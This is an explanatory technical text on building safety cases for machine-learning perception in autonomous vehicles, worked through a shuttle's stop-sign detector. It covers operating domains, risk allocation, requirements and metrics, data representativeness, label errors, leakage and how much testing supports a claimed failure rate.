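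*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds a level above SACE and AMLAS. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level claim is that deploying the system is ethically acceptable, taking into account who benefits and who bears the risk. A system argument built on SACE supports this claim, and component arguments built on AMLAS support the system argument.

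### Describing the operating domain

A description of the operating domain can miss a hazard if it is too coarse. The SACE guidance gives the example of an office robot whose domain includes "doors". Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may not detect a glass door, so the description has to include the doors' material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues recommend separate entries for adults and children. But every new entry multiplies the number of combinations engineers have to consider.

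In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect the detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. With three or four levels each, these features give 1,728 combinations. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a small part of the domain, such as a highway in sunshine, and adding rain and other conditions until the parts cover everything relevant. Engineers might leave out air temperature, for instance, if it does not affect how well a model detects lane markings, but they would record the decision so that others could check it.

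### Triggering conditions and the gap between intent and specification

In ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness of the system and can lead to harm. The weakness may be a limit on performance, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. Low winter sun behind a stop sign is then a triggering condition if it can make the detector miss the sign. The weakness may also be in the specification, which may omit what the shuttle should do when a worker at roadworks holds up a board that says "stop".

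Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, assess the harm that could follow, and change the system or restrict its use if the risk is too high. If the detector fails in low sun, they could add another sensor or suspend the service at certain times. They can't do this for conditions that nobody has thought of, so the standard also requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, connect the risks covered by ISO 21448 with the uncertainty that comes from using AI in an open environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, notes that both ISO 21448 and AMLAS give only high-level guidance, so developers have to work out the details for each system.

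In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". They give three causes: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) illustrates the third with a drive from York to London, a task whose details people can fill in as they go. A bus driver at the roadworks does not need a rule about whether a hand-held board counts as a stop sign, but the shuttle's engineers need either that rule or enough suitable photographs for the detector to learn the answer.

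Training on photographs does not close the gap, because developers still have to show that the model learned what they meant. Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by restricting the operating domain, using machine learning only for well-defined functions, and leaving some decisions to people. These measures also limit what the system can do. A shuttle confined to a few well-mapped streets, for example, is easier to specify but takes fewer people where they want to go.

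### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The project also needs an acceptance criterion. Under the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, developers keep improving a system until the next improvement would cost far more than its benefit justifies. There must also be an upper limit on risk, because a detector that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone could reasonably build and still be too dangerous to use.

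Another criterion is that the new system must be at least as good as the existing one. Habli and colleagues describe a wildfire-detection satellite that must not raise false alerts more often than the current service, which averages 52 a month. This kind of comparison requires a similar system with good records.

A net reduction in risk is easier to achieve, because the new system can be worse in some respects if it prevents more harm overall. Suppose the shuttle replaces a minibus and has half as many crashes, but injures more cyclists at junctions. It would meet this criterion even though cyclists were worse off. In the BIG argument, developers have to justify how they distribute benefits and risks, and rule out cases where some people bear the risk and get nothing in return.

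In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues assume that the project already has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", but they admit that it can be extremely hard to produce. One reason is that people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from an ordinary one, so matching the minibus's level of risk might not be enough.

### Assigning part of the risk to the detector

Suppose the project will tolerate one collision caused by a missed stop sign in a million hours of service. The highest acceptable chance of missing any one sign is then

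*p* = *R* / (*n* × *c* × *b*)

where *R* is the tolerable number of collisions per hour, *n* is the number of stop signs the shuttle passes in an hour, *c* is the chance that driving through a stop sign leads to a collision, and *b* is the chance that no other part of the system catches the mistake.

Let *R* be 10⁻⁶, *n* be 20 and *c* be 0.01. If the detector is the only safeguard, *b* is 1 and the detector may miss at most one sign in 200,000. If the shuttle also has a map that catches 99% of the signs the detector misses, *b* is 0.01 and the limit is one in 2,000. The AMLAS guidance allows this kind of looser requirement when other components provide redundancy. However, the 99% figure must hold for the signs that the detector misses, and a temporary sign at roadworks may be both hard to see and absent from the map.

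Shahbeigi and colleagues published a much more detailed chain for a car that stays in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). The probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They assigned 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this to one failure of the perception software, in which its estimate of the car's position is off by more than 0.66 metres for over 143 consecutive frames. The failure is defined by its duration because a sustained error can steer the car out of its lane, while a brief one does little harm. For the model that detects lane markings, they arrived at an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall (the share of real markings that it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

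The accuracy figure is less well supported than the rest of the chain. A reviewer could trace the requirement back to the hazard but would still have no good reason to accept the number. Because one bad frame often follows another, Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that each failure in a row is 1.05 times as likely as the one before. They calculated that the failure rate per frame had to be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then settled on 0.889, citing other safeguards and validation results, but did not show how these make up for an error rate four times as high. The calculation also looks doubtful. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the last, reproduces the limit of 0.027, but almost half of them are then greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability.

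### The published stop-sign requirements

Paterson and colleagues begin their stop-sign example by asking how many missed signs would be acceptable in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Taking into account the number of signs, the frame rate and the braking distance, they set three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect any stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
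- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

For the model, Paterson and colleagues replace these with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the model has to keep across the listed ranges of weather, light and damage. The figures illustrate the method, and the paper does not show the calculations behind them, but they are specific enough to test.

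### What "95% of frames" allows

At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. With 10 frames a second, the detector gets 57 looks at the sign. Some of them come too late. If the vehicle brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres to stop, which leaves about 30 frames before it has to start braking. (At 80 km/h it would need 99 metres, so the 80-metre limit only makes sense for an operating domain with low speeds.)

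As with the 3% error rate discussed earlier, the danger depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, and the vehicle's decision software needs detections in 15 of the 30 frames before it responds to the sign, the chance of too few detections is about one in nine trillion.

But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and always misses the twentieth, which has faded, also scores 95%. In the shuttle, it would miss one sign an hour on average. That is one sign in 20, which is 100 times the limit of one in 2,000.

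Both detectors meet the requirement if engineers pool the frames from all the signs. "Any stop sign" could also mean that the detector must reach 95% for each sign separately. This reading rules out the second detector, but it is too strict. A detector could miss at most two of 57 frames, so it would fail if a lorry hid the sign for a third of a second, even with dozens of clear frames left.

The limit on false detections has the same problem. There are 36,000 frames in an hour, and the limit allows the detector to report a nonexistent sign in up to 360 of them. If these errors are independent and the shuttle brakes only after three in a row, it will stop for no reason about once every 28 hours. But if the errors all come from advertising boards that look like stop signs for the whole approach, 360 frames are enough for six false stops an hour.

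### Writing the requirement per sign

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template for requirements on learned components. It has separate places for the context, the quantity to measure, the limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the probability of failure and the confidence in the result. With the invented figures for the shuttle, a better requirement might be:

> On approaches at up to 50 km/h, in each listed light and weather condition, the detector shall report a stop sign that applies to the shuttle in at least 15 of the last 30 frames before the braking point. The probability of failing to do so shall be at most 1 in 2,000 per approach, with 95% confidence.

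The requirement is now measured per approach to a sign, because the shuttle is in danger only when it misses the sign altogether. If a passing lorry blocks the sign in some frames, that does not matter as long as the detector sees it in enough others. Every approach to a sign that the detector never sees counts as a failure. Evidence is harder to collect, because 57 frames of one sign now amount to a single result. For false detections, the equivalent would be a limit on unnecessary stops per hour of driving.

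A limit on missed signs per approach can still hide a dangerous junction. If a city has 5,000 equally busy stop signs and a detector always misses two of them, it misses one approach in 2,500 and still passes. On a short fixed route like the shuttle's, engineers can list every sign and require the detector to meet the limit at each one.

### What an averaged score can hide

Mean average precision measures a detector's performance across a range of confidence cut-offs. The detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the system ignores boxes below some cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false reports but makes the system miss more signs. To calculate average precision, developers vary the cut-off, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share,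 divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes, so for stop signs alone the two are equal.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs in the test images with no false reports, and misses the rest however low the cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90, so the model meets its requirement, but it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that the model meets all three requirements on the detector. An average precision of 0.90 is not enough to show this. Average precision also summarises performance at many cut-offs, while the shuttle uses only one.

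The overlap measure can also miss errors in position. Suppose the system judges distance by the size of the sign, and a sign 80 metres away is nine pixels wide and nine high. If the detector draws a ten-by-ten box around it, the overlap is 81%, which would pass a common threshold of 50%. But the sign would appear to be 72 metres away, an error of eight metres when the limit is 1.2. Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that boxes with too little overlap also break the distance limit. Safety instead requires every box that breaks the distance limit to have too little overlap, and the box in this example breaks the limit but passes the overlap threshold.

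Averages can also combine easy conditions with hard ones. A detector that finds 98% of signs in daylight and 68% in the dark scores 95% on a test set in which one image in ten is dark. In late December, when at least a third of the shuttle's service is in dusk or darkness, the same detector would find at most 88% of signs.

Some errors are also more dangerous than others. As Hawkins and colleagues point out in the AMLAS guidance, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph, but both errors lower a model's accuracy by the same amount. The guidance therefore calls for requirements on the outputs that could lead to harm, and warns against relying on any single measure.

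Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient, so the researchers counted how often the model recommended a large change from one dose to the next. It did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. They added a penalty for large changes and retrained the model, which reduced the rate to 8%. This was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so the model would fail a requirement to be at least as good as current practice on this hazard.

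### Driving models with no separate detector

Some recent end-to-end driving models, called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a request in ordinary language, such as "turn left here", directly into driving actions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), they may brake for objects that do not exist or fail to detect pedestrians. Systems with a separate detector pose the same dangers, but vision-language-action models have no such detector to which engineers can assign part of the risk.

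*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument by instruction instead. Its method, RAISE, has one template for arguing that a vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Engineers then break each claim down by situation, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection. A conventional hazard analysis records only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extended it to include the expected results of safe instructions.

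They used the method to write part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research model, in the CARLA driving simulator. One goal is that SimLingo processes information from its camera "properly". That goal would have to cover reading stop signs along with everything else the camera sees, and it has no number attached. The templates help engineers organise an argument about instructions, but they don't provide the measurable requirements that a separate detector would have had.

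*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows what such requirements might look like. It runs driving models through the same scene twice with different instructions, both safe, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left would succeed half the time without following instructions at all, so the paper also counts how often a model carries out both. On 64 pairs of instructions, each in three wordings, SimLingo carried out 7.81% of the individual instructions but only 1.04% of the pairs. Across six models, when a model carried out one instruction, it failed to carry out the other 93.2% of the time.

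These figures undermine a claim that SimLingo reliably accepts safe instructions, but they are not rates of hazardous failure, because ignoring a safe instruction is not always dangerous. You and colleagues also tested six cases in which the models should have refused an instruction or found a safer alternative. The six models responded correctly in only three of 36 attempts. A model can have these problems and still score well on ordinary driving. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, the model Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and scored 97.17 out of 100 for driving, but it completed no pairs.

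Engineers could use paired tests to check how an end-to-end shuttle responds to stop signs. They would run the same approach with and without the sign, and require the shuttle to stop in the first case and drive on in the second if the way is clear. A model that had only learned to stop at junctions would fail the second run. But the tests would measure the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so if the shuttle drove past the sign, engineers would not know whether the model had missed it, misjudged the distance or braked too late.

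Some end-to-end models provide intermediate results. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses one called TransFuser++, which also outputs obstacle detections and lane estimates that a separate safety layer can check. Engineers could set requirements on outputs like these, but they would also have to show that the model's driving depends on those outputs, since a model might correctly report a stop sign and still drive past it.

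*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) divides the argument for an end-to-end vehicle by phase of development, from requirements to after deployment, so the argument does not need separate components. Someone still has to decide what the vehicle must do and how often it may fail. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public evidence so far for the safety of end-to-end driving consists of benchmark results.

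## Showing that the data represents the conditions of use

The shuttle's detector may miss at most one stop sign in 2,000 approaches in service. Engineers can only check this limit on recorded approaches, so they have to show that the recordings resemble the conditions in service. They have to show the same for the training photographs, which partly replace a written specification.

Those photographs can never cover every input, so safety depends on a property the National Academies describe as a form of smoothness. If an input lies between two training examples, the model's answer should lie between their labels. A detector trained on clean signs and badly faded ones should recognize a half-faded one. Some learning methods do not reliably behave this way, and smoothness does not help with inputs outside the range of the examples, such as a sign covered in snow when the training signs were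 only clean or faded.

### Four properties of the data

In AMLAS, engineers write requirements for the data under four headings. Paterson and colleagues give these examples for the stop-sign detector:

- Relevance, or how well the data match the place and equipment of use: the images must be representative of those from the vehicle's own camera, and every road sign in them must be one found on UK roads.
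- Completeness, or whether the data include all the conditions that matter: there must be samples of every viable combination of the six listed features, such as rain and glare.
- Accuracy, which includes correct labels: each box must contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Balance, or whether there are enough examples of each class: there must be equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code.

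Balance and relevance can conflict. Drivers pass many more speed-limit signs than stop signs, so a dataset with equal numbers of each does not resemble the road. Equal numbers help in training, because models otherwise tend to do better on common cases and worse on rare ones, but the error rate measured on such a dataset is not the error rate in service.

### Covering 1,728 combinations

Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three features have three, which gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). At 100 photographs per combination, the team would need 172,800, and it might wait years to photograph a severely damaged, half-hidden sign in heavy rain and thick fog.

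Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead of every combination. The six features have 183 such pairs, for example high fog with severe damage, and every photograph contains 15 of them. The team needs at least 16 combinations, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs, and 19 well-chosen combinations, about 1% of the full set, are enough.

Pairwise coverage can miss problems that appear only when three or more conditions coincide. The features form 847 triples, and 19 combinations can include at most 380 of them. Paterson and colleagues mention fog, an obscured sign and low light as a particularly hard combination. A pairwise set must include thick fog in the dark, thick fog with a half-hidden sign, and a half-hidden sign in the dark, but each pair can appear in a different photograph. All three conditions occur together in 48 of the 1,728 combinations, and the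 team might not test any of those 48. A reasonable compromise is to cover all the pairs and then add the larger combinations that experts expect to be difficult.

The levels also need definitions, since "high" rain may mean different things to the photographer and the operator. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses measurable bands for an automated parking system. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest of five fog bands has visibility below 60 metres. The published stop-sign requirement starts at 80 metres, so in that fog the camera could not see the sign for at least the first quarter of the approach. The project would have to exclude such fog from the operating domain or write a separate requirement for slower driving.

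### German photographs for British roads

Paterson and colleagues also show how a team might answer each data requirement. In their example, the images come from Germany, and the vehicle will use a different camera from the one that took them.

The team argues that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. But the lens, the exposure and the mounting height can also change how a distant sign looks. The team could get much better evidence by photographing the same signs with both cameras and comparing the detector's results.

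To account for the change of country, the team removes images of signs that do not apply in Britain. This satisfies the requirement as worded, but it adds no images of British roads. The stop sign is nearly identical in the two countries, a red octagon with the word STOP in white. The surroundings differ more, because British traffic keeps left and signs usually stand on the other side of the road.

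Steering models can fail badly in a country that drives on the other side of the road. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on American roads and tested on Australian highways, where its predictions swung between 50 degrees one way and 40 degrees the other. Further training on Australian images reduced the errors to about 5 degrees. Training on mirrored American images alone made the model worse, perhaps because mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on.

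A sign detector depends less directly on the side of the road. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, trained 19 models on signs from around the world, leaving out one region at a time and testing on a dataset from it. With Germany left out, the models recognised 90–95% of German signs. With Poland left out, 17 of them recognised 85–89% of Polish signs, and the other two recognised 96% and 97%. Models can therefore still recognise most signs in a new country, but how many they recognise depends on the country and the model in ways that are hard to predict. The test was also easier than the shuttle's task, because Zhao and colleagues cropped the images to the signs, so the models never had to find a sign in a street.

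People cannot always tell by looking whether a model trained on one set of signs will work on another. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on German pictograms did poorly on Austria's proposed new designs, even though these look more like the German ones than Austria's current designs do.

The team also had too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones, which are useful only if they resemble real rain closely enough. It counted how often each level of each feature appeared. These counts do not show that the data include every viable combination, because each level can appear often enough even if every rainy photograph was taken around midday.

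German images may still be good enough for training. Public collections contain few British photographs. Zhao and colleagues list one British source, with 2,217 images of eight kinds of sign, and a German source with 51,839 images. But the verification data should come from British roads and the shuttle's own camera. On a short fixed route, engineers can photograph every stop sign in many kinds of weather.

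### Missing and misplaced labels

Even photographs of the right road are poor evidence if their labels are wrong. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image collections. Workers drew a box around every object they could find, and then at least 11 people judged what was in each box. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and by 5% in Cityscapes, another such collection. In the original labels, missing boxes were much more common than boxes with the wrong class.

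The figure for KITTI depends partly on what counts as missing, because the dataset's makers deliberately marked some regions as "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues also counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators clearly agreed on. Missing boxes then fell from 57% to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI, and from 8.4% to 3.6% in Cityscapes. This count is too lenient for the stop-sign detector. The shuttle needs 39 metres to stop gently from 50 km/h, but if a sign is nine pixels high at 80 metres, it reaches 40 pixels only at 18 metres.

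Missing labels distort test results in favour of detectors that miss the same objects. The test counts a false detection when a detector finds an unlabelled sign, but no error when it overlooks the sign. Three detectors that Penquitt and colleagues trained on KITTI's original labels had an average precision of 65–79% on those labels but only about 27% on the new ones. On Cityscapes, the same types of detector scored a few points higher with the new labels, so engineers cannot assume that label errors always shift scores in the same direction.

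In the stop-sign example, the team checks the accuracy of the boxes in a random sample of the labelled images. Reviewers who look only at existing boxes will miss the signs that nobody boxed, so someone has to search each sampled image again in full. Software can help with this search but can't replace it. The best automatic method that Penquitt and colleagues tried found 44% of the label errors in Cityscapes, and only 28% of its suggestions were correct.

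Careful relabelling also misses some objects. Experts who reviewed the new Cityscapes labels found that 3.8% of objects still had no label. The shuttle may miss at most one sign in 2,000, or 0.05%, so engineers would need better labels than these or a way to correct the test result for label errors.

### Keeping the test data separate

Besides the verification data, AMLAS has two data sets that developers do see: development data for building the model and internal test data for comparing candidates. Choosing between candidates by their test results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose developers train 50 models that all miss 1% of signs in the long run, and test each one on 1,000 signs. The models will miss ten signs on average, but if the errors are independent, the best of the 50 will typically miss only about four by luck. Developers who report that model's test result will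 claim a miss rate of about 0.4% when the true rate is 1%.

Results can also look too good because of leakage, where the model has access during training to information it would not have in use. Splitting a video into training and test sets frame by frame is a common cause. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the shuttle moves only 1.4 metres between frames. If developers assign 80% of frames to training at random, about 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set that shows almost the same picture.

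Training and test data can overlap if several videos show the same place, even when each video is kept in one set. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models, lie within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data by location, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained models on each split and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

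Models that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they could not have learned the test locations. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. The proportion of scenes with a score of zero roughly doubled for two models, from 5.4% to 10.6% and from 2.7% to 5.5%. For the model with the largest loss, the drop was 6.9 points at places that a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models trained on the original data predicted roads outside the cameras' view.

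Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain good driving scores, because a model trained without data from Pittsburgh did no worse in tests that included computer-rendered views of the city. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The rendered scenes may explain the difference, but Poh and colleagues did not test this.

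A shuttle on a fixed route drives the same roads every day, so its detector can reasonably rely on familiarity with them. But a detector that has memorised where the signs are may report one that the council has removed, or miss a new one. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) relays advice to separate datasets by time as well as place. The shuttle's engineers could train on photographs from some months and test on later ones, including photographs of junctions where the signs have changed.

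Developers can also check for leakage by deliberately copying test images into the training set and measuring how much the detector's scores rise. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports that the scores rose sharply when the original training set was clean, but by 5% at most when the data already leaked. A small rise is therefore a warning sign, although it could also mean that the detector's scores were already close to perfect.

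### Cues that have nothing to do with the sign

Test data from the same places as the training data can also hide a model's reliance on the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested this with radar images of vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out and only a narrow frame of background left, a network named the right type of vehicle 73% of the time, about seven times as often as chance. In a second collection, networks using the background alone were right 75.6% of the time on scenes from the training data but 6.9% of the time on new scenes. Relying on the background also caused errors on new scenes, where removing it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, to 30.8%.

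The backgrounds of ordinary photographs contain similar cues. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained only on backgrounds identified the objects' categories about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

British junctions with a stop sign also have a thick white line across the road, so the shuttle's detector might learn to report a sign wherever the line appears. Engineers can check for this by comparing results with and without the sign, as in the paired tests of end-to-end models. They can edit the sign out of photographs or paste it into scenes without a line. The National Academies recommend such tests, as well as tools that show which parts of an image led to an answer. But editing tests only expose cues that someone suspects, and the National Academies say research still lacks practical ways to prevent or detect this kind of learning.

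### When the mix of conditions changes

The National Academies name three causes of distribution shift. The training data may leave out part of the operating domain, it may come from a simulator that differs from reality, or rare cases may become more common. This last change can raise the error rate even if the training data covered every condition and the model works as before.

Suppose the engineers test the shuttle's detector on 10,000 approaches, and the sun is low behind the sign in 1% of them. The detector misses 10% of those signs and 0.1% of the others. In winter, low sun affects 10% of approaches.

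| | Low sun | All other approaches | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 missed of 100 | About 10 missed of 9,900 | About 0.2% |
| Winter | 100 missed of 1,000 | 9 missed of 9,000 | About 1.1% |

If *p* is the share of approaches with low sun, the overall miss rate is *p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 0.1%. This rate rises more than fivefold because *p* has changed, even though the model is the same. If engineers report the miss rate for each condition separately, they can recalculate the overall rate for a new season or timetable.

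They need to do this with verification data anyway, because Paterson and colleagues recommend including more difficult cases than the vehicle would normally meet. The overall miss rate on such data may be much higher than in service, so it can reveal weaknesses but is not an estimate of how often the detector will fail. In the example, the rate for low sun also comes from only 100 approaches, so it is much less certain than the rate for the rest.

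According to the National Academies, a changed mix of cases is a frequent problem in medical imaging. Developers may train a system on data from a university hospital and then deploy it in a hospital that treats very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. This is a general observation, not a measurement. Suppose the system has a 10% error rate on patients with a certain condition and a 0.1% error rate on everyone else. If 1% of patients at the first hospital have the condition and 10% at the second do, the error rate at the second hospital will be more than five times that at the first.

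The recalculation assumes that error rates within each group stay the same. A new hospital may also have different scanners, which could raise the error rate in every group. The hospital would then need to test the system on its own patients' scans before relying on it.

### What nobody can check before deployment

Engineers can only recalculate for conditions they know about. The National Academies conclude that some assumptions behind learned components cannot be checked before deployment. The most important of these assumptions is that the training data vary in all the ways that will matter when something new appears.

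A network learns to represent the differences that helped it in training, and it may not represent others. Suppose none of the stop signs in the shuttle's training data has lights, and the council installs one with flashing lights around the edge. The detector may miss it. A novelty detector, which is supposed to raise an alarm when an input is unfamiliar, may also fail, because nothing in training required the network to represent the lights.

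Engineers can imitate a surprise by removing all photographs of snow-covered signs from the training data and then testing the detector on them. This measures how well the detector handles one kind of novelty that the engineers already know about. To predict how well it will handle others, they have to assume that known surprises are representative of future ones, and the National Academies say that this assumption cannot be tested before deployment either.

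The National Academies suggest that several teams draw up the data requirements independently, and treat good agreement between them as evidence that the requirements are valid. A condition that only one team lists is worth investigating. Agreement is less informative, because engineers with similar training may overlook the same conditions. The safety case should therefore state that it assumes unknown conditions are covered, and the project will need ways to detect a shift in operating conditions and limit the harm if that assumption is false.

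## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

The shuttle's detector may miss at most one stop sign in 2,000 approaches, and engineers must show this with 95% confidence. Even if the recordings represent the service perfectly, they must still work out how many approaches to test. The number is manageable for this detector, but it quickly becomes impossibly large as the tolerable failure rate falls.

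### Testing without a failure

Suppose the detector misses each sign with probability *p*, and each approach is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers want a test that a detector no better than the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, so they need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The test therefore needs about 3/*p* approaches, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

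With a limit of one in 2,000, the test requires exactly 5,990 approaches. The shuttle passes 20 signs an hour for 12 hours a day, so it could complete them in 25 days. If the shuttle had no map to catch the detector's mistakes, the limit would be one in 200,000, and the same test would take almost seven years.

The formula also works for failures per hour. To show a rate below one failure per million hours, engineers need three million failure-free hours, which would take one vehicle 342 years of continuous running. To show a rate below one per billion hours, they need three billion failure-free hours, which would take a fleet of 10,000 vehicles 34 years of continuous running.

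For whole vehicles, a natural target is the human crash rate. If human drivers in Germany have one collision per 3.85 million km, an automated vehicle needs to drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show that it is at least as good (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017, *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*). The required distance depends heavily on what counts as a collision. *Driving to Safety*, an online calculator, lists German rates for 2019 that amount to one crash per 281,000 km and one death per 250 million km. For those rates, the required distances are about 840,000 km without a crash and 750 million km without a death.

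The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a detector that passes it meets the limit. That probability also depends on how good the detector was likely to be, given what was known before the test.

### When the detector misses a sign

The failure rate may still be below the limit after a single miss, but showing that it is takes a longer test. The table gives the number of approaches needed for 95% confidence if engineers decide in advance how many misses to allow.

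| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | With a limit of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 12,600 |
| 3 | 7.8/*p* | 15,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*p* | 33,900 |

One collision would likewise raise the German distance from 11.6 million km to about 18.3 million.

Setting the number of allowed misses in advance matters because extending the test after a miss gives the detector another chance to pass. Suppose engineers plan for no misses, see one, and extend the test to 9,500 approaches, accepting the detector if they see no more. The chance that a detector exactly at the limit passes then rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the test after every miss raises it further.

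Allowing some misses also makes a good detector more likely to pass. A detector that misses one sign in 4,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 5,990 approaches without a miss. It has about a 76% chance of passing the longest test in the table. To have a 90% chance of passing the shortest test, the one with 5,990 approaches, a detector would have to miss only about one sign in 57,000.

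### What the formula assumes

The shuttle's 5,990 approaches are not independent, because it passes the same few signs all day in the same weather. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If approaches come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* approaches are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 240 approaches a day and a correlation of 0.1, the 25 days are worth about 240 independent approaches. With no misses, they would support an upper limit of about one miss in 80 approaches.

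Engineers can reduce the correlation by spreading the tests over more days, seasons and signs, but some will remain because every test uses the same model with the same weaknesses.

The test must also have the same mix of conditions as the service, so more approaches in June would not support a failure rate claimed for December. Someone has to notice every failure, which means that a person or another reliable source must check each approach. Otherwise, if the shuttle drives through an empty junction, nobody may realise that the detector missed the sign.

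Finally, the system must stay the same. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) lists the large amount of new data needed for each new version as the main drawback of statistical methods. If developers fix the cause of a miss by retraining the detector, the earlier approaches tested only the old detector. The new one may well be better, but the formula cannot account for that, so strictly the count goes back to zero. A company that releases an update every three months and wants to show a rate below one in a million hours would need about 1,370 vehicles running day and night between releases.

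The consequences are less severe for a detector, because engineers can run the new version on the old recordings in a few hours, provided that the developers have not used those recordings to improve it. Replay cannot properly test a whole vehicle, because a new version might have braked earlier, and everyone around it would have behaved differently. Engineers need simulation for that, and evidence that the simulation is realistic.

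### The classic arguments about the limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA began with the arithmetic above and then considered two ways around it. One was to track how the time between failures grows as developers fix bugs and project the trend forward. But at very low failure rates, collecting enough failures to establish the trend also takes too long. The other was to use several versions of the software, written by separate teams, so that all of them would have to fail together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence at these rates is as impractical as testing the system directly.

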